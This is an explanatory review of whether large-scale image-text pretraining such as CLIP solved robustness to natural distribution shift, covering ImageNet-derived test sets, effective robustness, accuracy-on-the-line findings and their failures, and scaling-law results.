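# Did Large-Scale Pretraining Solve Robustness to Natural Distribution Shift?

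## What the question is and what was believed in 2021

Machine learning fits a model to a collection of examples, the training data, and then applies it to new data. Developers usually check the model on a test set, a part of the same collection that they held out of training. A good score on the test set predicts a good score in use only if the new data resemble the collection. Often they do not, because hospitals buy new scanners, cameras move, and words change meaning. Researchers call such a difference a *distribution shift*, and they call a model robust if it keeps its accuracy across one. Since 2021 they have disagreed about how far training on hundreds of millions of examples from the web makes models robust.

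Camera traps give a fairly clean example of natural distribution shift. Biologists leave these cameras in the wild, where they take a picture when something warm or moving passes. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used 57,868 images from twenty camera traps in the American Southwest and trained a classifier on pictures from ten of them. The classifier named the wrong animal in 19.06% of images taken on other days at the same ten locations, and in 41.04% of images from nine new locations. The region and the species were the same, and the overall mix of species was similar enough that it probably does not explain the higher error. The background, the lighting and in some cases the type of camera were different. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error was still more than twice as high at the new locations.

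A model can lose more accuracy when it is used farther from where its training images were taken. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) reported that accuracy sometimes collapses in a new region, where both the backgrounds and some of the species are new to the model. Researchers are still working on this problem. *WildIng* (2026) studies the same kind of geographical shift, using the images from the Southwest together with images from the African savanna.

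### Kinds of shift

*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a distribution shift as p_train ≠ p_test, meaning that the training and test data come from different probability distributions. With x for the input and y for the correct label, the survey separates three cases. In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. For example, a coyote in front of an unfamiliar hillside is still a coyote. In label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change but each class looks the same as before, as when one valley holds more bobcats than another. In concept shift, the relation between input and label, p(y|x), changes. The survey's opening example fits this third case. A model trained before 2023 may name Paris Saint-Germain as Lionel Messi's team, although the right answer to the same question has become Inter Miami.

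Data are *in-distribution* (ID) if they come from the same source as the training data and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if they come from a different one. Both terms are relative to the training set. A cartoon of a lighthouse is OOD for a model trained only on photographs, but may be ID for a model trained on data from across the web.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) also distinguishes natural from synthetic shifts, following earlier work by Taori and colleagues. A natural shift arises from how real data vary, and researchers test robustness to it with newly collected images. A program creates a synthetic shift by altering existing test images, for instance by adding noise or blur. The best-known synthetic test, ImageNet-C, applies 19 such corruptions at increasing severity, according to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models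 Explain Generalization?* (2024). Taori and colleagues insisted on the distinction partly because several techniques that helped on synthetic shifts did not consistently help on natural ones.

### The standard image tests

Most of the evidence on natural shift in images comes from ImageNet and from a family of test sets built around it.

**ImageNet** is a collection of labelled web images in 1,000 classes, with about 1.28 million images for training and 50,000 for validation. It has long been the standard test for image classifiers. Its annotators were told to collect only photographs, not paintings or drawings.

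**ImageNetV2** is a set of 10,000 new images that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They repeated the procedure used to build the original ImageNet validation set, with the same photo site, a similar upload period and the same labelling instructions. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images than on the original set. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to a decade of tuning models on the original set.

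**ImageNet-R** contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues gathered them mainly from Flickr for *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020). ResNet-50, a widely used image network, misclassified 7.9% of the ordinary ImageNet pictures in those classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

**ImageNet-Sketch** consists of black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes. The sketches lack colour and most surface texture, so a model has to classify them mainly by shape.

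**ImageNet-A** contains 7,500 unaltered images from 200 classes, selected because they are hard for ImageNet models to classify. This selection accounts for part of those models' low scores, so a different kind of model might score higher for that reason alone.

**ObjectNet** consists of photographs of household objects with unusual positions, viewpoints and backgrounds. It shares many classes with ImageNet, so researchers can test an ImageNet model on it without retraining.

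In 2020 no known method helped on all shifts of this kind. Hendrycks and colleagues found an exception to the pessimism of Taori and colleagues using data augmentation, which distorts training images in varied ways. Combining two augmentation methods cut ResNet-50's error on renditions from 63.9% to 53.2%. But when they trained classifiers on shop fronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico and tested them on shop fronts in France, error rates roughly doubled, and none of the augmentations they tried helped much. Their explanation was that augmentation mainly weakens a model's reliance on texture, whereas French shops differ in architecture and design.

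### How CLIP works

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021. Radford and colleagues trained it on 400 million images paired with their accompanying text, which they collected from the internet. To cover a broad range of subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. The query list started with every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia.

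The model has two parts. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Training proceeds in batches of N = 32,768 pairs. Within a batch the program compares every image with every caption by cosine similarity, which is high when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. It then adjusts both encoders so as to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and to lower that of the N² − N false ones, more than a billion in each batch. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity of image i and caption j, multiplied by a factor that the training also adjusts, the quantity to minimise is

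L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ) ) ]

The first logarithm measures how clearly the true caption of image i stands out among all captions in the batch, and the second measures how clearly the true image of caption i stands out among all images in the batch.

To use CLIP as a classifier, one puts each class name into a phrase such as "A photo of a banana", runs the phrases through the text encoder and the picture through the image encoder, and chooses the class whose phrase is most similar to the picture. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labeled examples that ResNet-50 was trained on. The wording of the phrases affects accuracy somewhat. A bare class name can be ambiguous (ImageNet has one "crane" class for the bird and another for the machine), and adding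 "A photo of a" by itself raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

This is *zero-shot* classification, which means using a model on a task without training it on that task's own labelled examples. In computer vision, the term usually refers to categories absent from the training data, but Radford and colleagues apply it to datasets on which the model was not trained. CLIP may well have processed thousands of captioned images of bananas, including drawings, before it was first tested on one. Radford and colleagues also acknowledge that they repeatedly consulted full validation sets while building the model, so its development was not blind to the tests.

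On the natural-shift tests, zero-shot CLIP lost much less accuracy than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet score. Radford and colleagues suggested that large-scale pretraining, together with zero-shot and few-shot evaluation, promotes more robust systems. The stronger conclusion, that scale was on its way to solving the problem, goes beyond what they wrote. In their limitations section, they describe CLIP as an attempt to get around brittle generalization by training on data so varied that everything will be effectively in-distribution, and they call this "a naive assumption".

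### The opposing statement of 2021

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, 2021), a research agenda that cites CLIP, treated the problem as wide open. It listed robustness first among four areas in need of work, and was concerned less with average accuracy than with the *long tail*, the many kinds of input that are each rare but together common. Its example is the stop sign. A stop sign may be tilted, half hidden or displayed on a panel of lights. A driver should also ignore some stop signs, such as one printed on a shirt, one on the side of a bus, or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. These two groups of cases call for different abilities. More pictures of tilted signs should help a system recognise them, but a system that perfectly recognises the sign on a shirt may still stop for it when it shouldn't.

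Hendrycks and colleagues concluded from this that existing massive datasets are not enough. They wrote that models trained on internet data and on petabytes of driving data were still not robust to rare road situations. Their support for this is thin, a reference to a presentation by the carmaker Tesla, and the text sets out an agenda and reports no experiment. They accept that data and parameter count largely determine how well many systems perform, and they propose that researchers create "highly unusual but helpful data sources". They therefore dispute the idea that more of the usual data will be enough.

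The agenda also set a higher standard than the image tests did, calling for more than human-level robustness because people also handle black swans badly. A *black swan* is a rare, high-impact event outside the experience on which a system was built, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 as examples. They also expected larger and more tightly connected systems, with more feedback loops, to make extreme events more extreme. Their precedent was the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems reacted to one another and erased about a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes.

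For testing, they asked researchers to prefer "wild" shifts, which cause large drops in accuracy, to "mild" ones. ImageNetV2 looks mild by this criterion, with a drop of 11 to 14 points. Even that may be too high. A later analysis, which Hendrycks and colleagues report in the study of renditions, corrected for a statistical bias in how the set was built and found a drop of 3.6 points. ImageNet-R looks wild, with a gap of 56 points for ResNet-50. But whether a shift is wild depends on the model as well as the test, so a wild test can become mild when the next model's training data include similar images.

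### What "scale" and "solved" can mean

People debating scale often conflate three things that can vary separately: the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the number of training examples, and the range of sources, subjects and styles those examples cover.

When Hendrycks and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with the larger ResNet-152, the error on ImageNet-R, a test set of renditions, fell from 63.9% to 58.7%. Pretraining ResNet-50 on about ten times as many labelled images, from an extended version of ImageNet, reduced it only to 62.8%. The extended version also has some 21,000 classes, so this comparison does not completely isolate the effect of quantity. Pretraining on roughly a billion Instagram images could help, but Instagram contains renditions and ImageNet excludes them, so they declined to count this as evidence that quantity alone works. CLIP differed from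 earlier ImageNet models in the number and breadth of its training examples and in its use of captions, so its success could not by itself show which of these was responsible.

The word "solved" is also unclear. It could mean that OOD accuracy equals ID accuracy, which is how Radford and colleagues define an ideal robust model. But a smaller gap doesn't always mean a more accurate model. In the study of renditions, a model trained to withstand adversarial attacks had a gap of 43.5 points, compared with 56.0 for a plain ResNet-50. Yet it had a higher error rate on both renditions and ordinary pictures, with the latter rising from 7.9% to 25.1%.

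One could instead ask for human-level accuracy on both the familiar and the unfamiliar data, but the human level depends heavily on the task. When Radford and colleagues had five people sort photographs into 37 breeds of cat and dog without any examples, the people averaged 54%, while zero-shot CLIP reached 93.5%. Zero-shot CLIP was weak at counting objects and reading traffic signs, which people do reliably without special training. A claim of human-level performance on a single test had already misled people in 2015, when a model passed the human score on ImageNet. Later studies kept finding that such models made simple mistakes.

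The most demanding meaning of robustness is reliability on rare events, which average accuracy barely measures. If one input in a thousand is of some dangerous and unusual kind, a model that fails on all of them loses only a tenth of a percentage point of average accuracy. Yang and colleagues judge that even today's very large models remain bounded by their training data and can still give confident wrong answers in rare edge cases.

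## How robustness is measured: accuracy on the line and effective robustness

A network that classifies ordinary ImageNet pictures well will usually also do well on sketches, video frames and new photographs, even if its developers did nothing to make it robust. Ranking models by OOD accuracy therefore largely ranks them by general quality. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. One gets 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted test. The other gets 90% and 76%. The second model scores one point higher on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points from the standard test, while the first model's drops by only 5. Taori and colleagues would call the first model more robust.

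A model's *effective robustness* is the out-of-distribution accuracy it achieves beyond what one should expect from its in-distribution accuracy.

### The calculation

The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect baseline models, which had no special treatment for robustness and no training data beyond the standard training set. Taori and colleagues used 78 such ImageNet models.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on the ID test and on the OOD test, using only the classes that the two share. ObjectNet has 113 classes in common with ImageNet, so for that comparison the ID accuracy also comes from those 113 classes.
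3. Transform both accuracies with logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).
4. Fit a straight line to the transformed values, logit(OOD) = a + b · logit(ID).
5. For the model under study, find the OOD accuracy that the line predicts from its ID accuracy, and subtract this prediction from the OOD accuracy it actually reached.

If β(x) is the prediction for a model with ID accuracy x, converted back to an ordinary percentage, the effective robustness of a model f is

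ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)), where β(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a − b · logit(x)))

The logit stretches the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%. Raising accuracy from 50% to 55% adds 0.20 to the logit, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, which fits the intuition that the last errors are the hardest to remove. The transformation also keeps the fitted line from predicting accuracies above 100%. Taori and colleagues chose it because it gave the straightest lines.

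In an example with invented numbers, the line has slope b = 1 and intercept a = −0.6. For a model with 75% ID accuracy, logit(0.75) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Subtracting 0.6 leaves 0.50, which corresponds to an OOD accuracy of about 62.2%. If the model reaches 69%, it has about 6.8 points of effective robustness. A second model has 90% ID accuracy and about 83.2% OOD accuracy. Its gap between the two tests is 6.8 points, close to the first model's 6, but its effective robustness is zero because the line predicts exactly that OOD accuracy for a model with 90% ID accuracy.

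Higher effective robustness, like a smaller gap between the two tests, can come with lower accuracy on both. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the OOD accuracy of the treated model minus that of the same model without the treatment. On ImageNet-Vid-Robust, which scores a model by its worst answer among neighbouring video frames, models trained to withstand adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 models among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points, which means they were on average less accurate on this test than the untreated model.

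Effective robustness also depends on the choice of baseline models and ID test set. ImageNet is an awkward ID test set for CLIP, which learned from a different distribution, and some researchers have since used several ID test sets at once.

### How straight the line is

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. For the baseline models, r², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, rounds to 1.00 on ImageNetV2. It is 0.95 on ObjectNet and on the main frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.83 on YTBB-Robust, a second set of video frames whose categories match ImageNet's less closely.

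Most methods designed to make models robust left them on or near the line. Effective robustness to synthetic shifts was a poor guide to effective robustness on ImageNetV2. Among the non-baseline models, the correlation was only 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. The models that did rise above the line were mainly ones trained on much more data, and their gains on ImageNetV2 were small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line. Several models first trained on a billion Instagram images were about 1.5 points above it, and a model that used 300 million images from a Google collection was 1.1 points above it. Another model trained on the same Google collection was 0.23 points below the line, despite having about 300 times as much data as a standard ImageNet model.

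The gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, the test set of renditions, reaching 29.1 points for models trained on extra data. But Taori and colleagues did not know how many renditions the extra data contained, so they had the same reason for caution as Hendrycks and colleagues.

To separate the effect of data quantity from that of data source, Taori and colleagues trained models on random fractions of ImageNet, from one half down to one thirty-second, and in a second experiment on 500, 250 or 125 of its classes. Models trained on less data were less accurate on both tests, but their effective robustness did not change. The researchers point out that these experiments only shrink ImageNet, so the results cannot rule out that quantity starts to matter in much larger datasets.

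Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested whether the pattern holds beyond ImageNet. They trained and evaluated more than 3,000 models on several tasks, including CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, and two datasets from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts. They used the probit, Φ⁻¹(p), instead of the logit. The probit is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution and has almost the same effect. The table gives some of their results.

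| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 (new images, same collection procedure) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (same classes, images from ImageNet) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with synthetic fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
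| Computer-rendered objects | Same objects, other lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
| Camera traps, models pretrained on ImageNet | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, old methods such as nearest neighbours, which compares a picture with stored examples, fell on the same line as modern neural networks. Miller and colleagues then varied one factor at a time. They changed the model size and the settings of the training algorithm, evaluated networks after every pass through the training data, and trained on random subsets containing 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10. Each change moved models up or down the same line, with an R² of 0.99 in each case. They found the same on four other shifts, including the one in satellite images.

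Scaling up can mean, among other things, using a larger model or a larger sample from the same source. Within the range that Miller and colleagues tested, either change should raise OOD accuracy without adding effective robustness. The higher accuracy is still useful, because users care how often a model is right. But model size and sample size alone can't explain why a model like CLIP is unusually robust, unless their effects change at scales far beyond those tested.

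### Why there might be a line at all

The older theory of distribution shift bounds the difference between ID and OOD accuracy by a measure of distance between the two distributions. OOD accuracy could therefore fall anywhere in a band around ID accuracy, so the theory did not predict a line. Miller and colleagues offer a simple model that does produce one.

Suppose there are two classes, and the examples of each form a round Gaussian cloud in a space of d dimensions. The clouds are centred at μ and −μ and have spread σ. The shift moves the centres to ±(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and multiplies the spread by γ. A linear classifier with weights θ labels a point by the sign of θ·x. Its ID accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)), because θ·x is itself normally distributed. Doing the same for the shifted clouds gives

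Φ⁻¹(acc_OOD) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_ID) + (β/(γσ)) · (θ·Δ)/‖θ‖

The first term on the right is a straight line with slope α/γ. The second depends on how closely the classifier's weights align with the direction of the shift. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any fixed one, so this term is typically on the order of 1/√d, which is nearly zero when d = 100,000. All linear classifiers then fall close to the same line, however they were trained. For example, if α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 95% ID accuracy will have about 87.5% OOD accuracy.

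The derivation requires θ to be independent of Δ, so the training data must contain no information about the direction of the shift. Miller and colleagues note that pretraining on other data can violate this condition. A model that has already learned from examples of the shift may have weights that suit it, and can lie above the line. Two Gaussian clouds are much simpler than photographs, but the analysis suggests why broader data might raise a model above the line when more data from the same source does not.

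### Where the line fails

Miller and colleagues found one clear failure of the correlation, on Camelyon17, where models must detect breast cancer in tissue samples from a hospital absent from the training data. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each kind of model over ten training runs did not remove this spread, and pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Heavily distorting the training images narrowed the spread but did not eliminate it. Effective robustness has no meaning in such a case, because there is no reliable prediction to subtract from a model's measured accuracy. A new hospital also cannot infer from a good score on familiar data whether a model will work there.

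Some synthetic shifts also break the linear trend. When Miller and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 images, changing each pixel independently, R² fell to 0.44. A possible reason, based on their Gaussian model, is that neighbouring pixels in real images vary together, and noise without this structure changes the shape of the data distribution as well as its spread. They tested this by adding noise with the same covariance as the images, and R² rose to 0.93. This is decent support for the theory on one kind of shift, but it does not explain the Camelyon17 results.

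ImageNet-A consists of images that ResNet-50 misclassified, and the line bends at ResNet-50's accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that weaker models score close to chance on ImageNet-A. For stronger models, each additional point of ImageNet accuracy brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. Someone who fitted a single line to all the models would misjudge most of them and might mistake the steep part for a breakthrough in robustness.

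Pretrained models sometimes follow a different line. Miller and colleagues took models pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on each task's data. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, these models were more accurate but stayed on the ordinary line. On the camera-trap images they formed a different one, perhaps because ImageNet photographs show animals and objects from more viewpoints than a set of fixed cameras does. ImageNet models applied to CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning (zero-shot) also formed a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on both tests. Two zero-shot CLIP models were only slightly above the ordinary CIFAR-10 line and below the line for the zero-shot ImageNet models. So CLIP's advantage over ordinary training already varied between shifts in 2021.

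The relation can also reverse, so that models with higher ID accuracy have lower OOD accuracy. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) credits Teney and colleagues with showing that, on some real datasets, a more varied selection of models produces patterns other than the rising line. If so, part of the regularity in earlier studies may come from testing similar models. Sanyal and colleagues (2024) traced a reversed relation to mislabelled training examples combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. To memorise a wrong label, a model has to associate it with some feature, and an irrelevant one works until the shift changes it.

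### Whether a clean line is a bad sign

A *spurious feature* is a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model trained to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays. The model relied on the chest tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition. Such a model can miss the patients who most need a diagnosis, because they have no tube yet.

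*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) disputes many researchers' view that accuracy on the line shows spurious features do little harm in practice. In domain generalization, which develops training methods for data from new sources, models trained with the standard method often have the best OOD accuracy, ahead of models trained to ignore spurious features. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues argue that this happens because most of the tests contain no shift in spurious features large enough to reduce accuracy.

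Suppose one model identifies the animal in a picture only from the background, and the background matches the animal in 95% of training pictures. A second model uses the animal itself and is right 90% of the time everywhere. On ID data, the background model is more accurate, at 95% to 90%. If the background matches in only half of the OOD pictures, the background model's accuracy drops to 50%, and the model with the higher ID accuracy has the lower OOD accuracy. But if the background still matches in 93% of the OOD pictures, the background model is more accurate there too. The two models then fit a rising line when OOD accuracy is plotted against ID accuracy, and the test doesn't reveal that one of them ignores the animal.

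Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive conditions under which a shift reveals reliance on spurious features, and show that ID and OOD accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation when those conditions hold. They call a test *misspecified* if it is meant to measure this reliance but cannot. Most of the datasets they examined from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used collections, show the strong correlation. In a later version of the paper, they recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which change the usual associations without anyone designing them to.

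This criticism applies to tests of whether a model relies on the wrong cue. It matters less to someone who wants to know whether a better ImageNet model will also do better on newly collected photographs, because a clean line is informative about that. The criticism also limits what effective robustness can show, because researchers can compute it only where a line exists, and by this argument those are the shifts on which spurious features do the least damage. A model can therefore have high effective robustness on these shifts and still rely heavily on misleading cues.

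The same difficulty affects attempts to predict accuracy before deployment. Baek and colleagues point out in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that the line helps in choosing between models but does not give their actual OOD accuracy without labelled OOD data, which a user in a new setting often lacks. Some algorithms estimate this accuracy from unlabelled data instead. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such algorithms and found that they fail on datasets whose subgroups carry a strong spurious correlation. When the evaluators split another dataset, PACS, into subgroups by object category, without such a correlation, the five algorithms they tried did not fail this way.

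### Averages that hide a reversal

Models with higher ID accuracy may do better on an OOD test set as a whole but worse on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched for such subsets with a method they call OODSelect. For each dataset, they trained between 710 and 4,200 models on the same ID data and recorded which models classified each OOD example correctly. They then used an optimisation program to search for a subset of a given size on which accuracy had the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy. They measured this correlation on models not used in the search.

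One of the datasets comes from camera traps in the American Southwest. Across 2,980 models trained on three locations and tested on a fourth, the correlation between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy was 0.89. On a subset of about 1,000 pictures, 16% of the total, it was −0.77. The subset includes partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while the remaining pictures look like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. Choosing the model with the highest ID accuracy would therefore tend to give worse accuracy on the subset.

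The reversal was most extensive for chest X-rays. The models had to decide whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, and the test images came from a hospital system outside the training data. The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 test images but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000 (77%). In PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest subset the method found with a clearly negative correlation made up only 6% of the test images.

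Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues give fairly good evidence that the search does not find a reversal merely because it can try so many subsets. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the most often misclassified images had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not produce the reversal. The X-ray result also held, though more weakly, when the search and the check used models from different architecture families. The search found only a small subset in PACS, which is further evidence that the method does not produce large reversals on every dataset.

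It is less clear what the subsets have in common. Patient records for the X-rays show that one group of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs was more common in the subset than in the full test set (68% against 61%), but that difference is modest for such a strong reversal. Most of the other datasets have no comparable records, and AI models asked to describe the subsets gave inconsistent results. A hospital therefore could not use these findings to predict which of its patients a better-scoring model would serve worse. A negative correlation also does not imply low accuracy, since every model remained above chance on the selected tissue images. The wording in the NeurIPS version of the paper is slightly more cautious than in the earlier one. The positive correlation "can be" an artifact of averaging, where the earlier abstract had "is often".

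Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues respond to the objection that a cue isn't spurious if it still helps on average in new places. They argue that the average may hold only because the training and test data share the same social or historical bias, such as associations between occupation and gender, while the cue still harms the people it does not fit. On this view, the disagreement is partly about whose errors count, which a correlation coefficient cannot settle.

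They also tested vision-language models, such as CLIP, without training them on the tasks. On the same selected subsets the correlation was positive again, from 0.62 on VLCS, a set of everyday photographs, to 0.94 on the chest X-rays and 1.00 on the tissue samples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence that large-scale pretraining removes the problem. The models were not trained specifically on the ID data, so the ID and OOD data may have been equally unfamiliar to them. Or both may have been familiar, because many of these datasets are public and may have been in the pretraining data.

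## What large-scale pretraining achieved on the standard tests

Before CLIP, even training on much more data had raised models' accuracy on ImageNetV2 only about two points above what their ImageNet accuracy predicted. Radford and colleagues tested zero-shot CLIP on seven natural shifts that Taori and colleagues had studied: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and two sets of video frames. They compared average accuracy across the seven with average accuracy on the corresponding ImageNet classes. ResNet-101, a standard network trained only on ImageNet, makes five times as many mistakes on the shifted images as on the ImageNet validation set. Every zero-shot CLIP model did much better on the shifted images than its ImageNet accuracy predicted, and CLIP reduced the gap between the two averages by up to 75%.

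### CLIP against a model with the same ImageNet score

Radford and colleagues also compared the best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 that has the same ImageNet accuracy. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | 39.7 |
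| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | 74.4 |

The two models have the same accuracy on ImageNet, so each difference is a gain in OOD accuracy. If ResNet-101 lies near the line, each is also a gain in effective robustness of about the same size. These gains are very large by the standards of 2020.

The largest gain, on ImageNet-A, partly reflects how that test was built. It collects the mistakes of ResNet-50, so the closely related ResNet-101 starts near zero. CLIP's 88.9% on ImageNet-R doesn't show that it classifies drawings more accurately than photographs, because models also score higher on ordinary photographs of that test's 200 classes than on ImageNet as a whole. On ImageNetV2, the test most like the original, the gap to ImageNet shrank from 11.9 points with ResNet-101 to 6.1 with CLIP.

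Some of CLIP's improvement on video came from its flexible labels, which are useful in practice but don't reflect better visual recognition. One of the video sets has a "person" class, which ImageNet lacks, so evaluators credit an ImageNet model with "person" when it answers baseball player, bridegroom or scuba diver. With CLIP, they can use "person" as the label. Replacing ImageNet's class names with each dataset's own raised CLIP's accuracy by 26.9 points on that set and by 8.3 on the other video set. It raised effective robustness by an average of 5 points across all seven tests.

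When OpenAI announced CLIP, it conjectured that earlier models fell so short because they "cheat" by optimising for the benchmark, like a student who studies only past exam questions. To test this, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's image vectors using ImageNet's labelled training images. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven shifted sets fell slightly, so most of CLIP's effective robustness disappeared. The result fits the conjecture but, as Radford and colleagues acknowledged, does not show that CLIP was robust because it had avoided ImageNet's labels. OpenAI also reported that zero-shot CLIP read only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, against 99.75% for people, and described its generalization to images not covered in pretraining as poor.

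Later measurements show that the advantage does not depend on OpenAI's own model or data. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (*Interpreting CLIP*, 2023) examined 16 zero-shot CLIP models with five network designs, trained on six collections of about 12 million to 2 billion captioned images. For each design, the zero-shot models had the highest effective robustness over the five image tests in the table. Networks of the same designs trained only on ImageNet had no effective robustness, and typically lost more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets.

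Crabbé and colleagues also mention an objection by Shi and colleagues (2023), who used YFCC-15M, a collection of captioned web photographs, as an additional ID test. Measured against that test, none of the models, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the others. So CLIP's effective robustness is partly due to ImageNet accuracy underestimating how well CLIP can do on other data. The objection doesn't apply to CLIP's OOD accuracy, which doesn't depend on the choice of ID test. CLIP classifies 60% of the sketches correctly, compared with 25% for ResNet-101.

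### More data, more computation

Google's ALIGN and BASIC soon extended the approach. ALIGN used 1.8 billion image-text pairs, more than four times as many as CLIP. BASIC used up to 6.6 billion pairs and an image encoder with 2.4 billion parameters, which Google first trained on labelled images. BASIC reached 85.7% on ImageNet without fine-tuning on it, 9.5 points more than CLIP. It also beat CLIP on the shifted tests, by between 6.8 points (ImageNet-R) and 15.9 points (ImageNet-Sketch).

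On the logit scale, BASIC's accuracy is 0.63 higher than CLIP's on ImageNet and about 0.57 higher on each of ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. If the baseline line has a slope near 1, BASIC is no further above it than CLIP on these three tests, so it has no more effective robustness there despite being much more accurate. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, BASIC's gains over CLIP are 1.02 and 0.74, more than its ImageNet score would suggest. This comparison is rough because some of the tests use only part of ImageNet's classes.

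BASIC also differed from CLIP in too many ways to tell which difference helped. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues ran a more controlled study in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, using public data and the open-source OpenCLIP code. They trained models of five sizes on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion pairs from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They also varied the number of samples seen during training from 3 to 34 billion, counting repeats of the same image. They did not run every combination, because the largest models cost too much.

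Accuracy improved steadily when model size, data and training length grew together. Cherti and colleagues took the best models at each level of computation and fitted a power law,

E = β · C^α

where E is the error rate and C is the total computation, the cost of processing one sample times the number of samples seen. A more negative α means that error falls faster. They did the same for OpenAI's CLIP models.

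| Models | α on ImageNet | α on five shifted tests | Fall in shifted error per tenfold computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, trained on LAION | −0.11 | −0.13 | 26% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | −0.16 | −0.24 | 42% |

The last column is calculated from the exponents. Halving the error on the shifted tests takes about 200 times the computation at the OpenCLIP rate and about 18 times at the OpenAI rate. But the OpenAI exponents are much less certain than their two decimal places suggest, because they are based on only three models.

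For OpenCLIP, the exponents on ImageNet and on the shifted tests are close. Cherti and colleagues take this as a sign that gains on ImageNet bring corresponding gains under shift. In the terms of the previous section, scaling seems to have mostly raised these models' OOD accuracy by moving them up their own line, which already lay above the line for ImageNet-trained models. The OpenAI models' error fell noticeably faster on the shifted tests than on ImageNet, so their effective robustness may have risen too, but three models are too few to tell.

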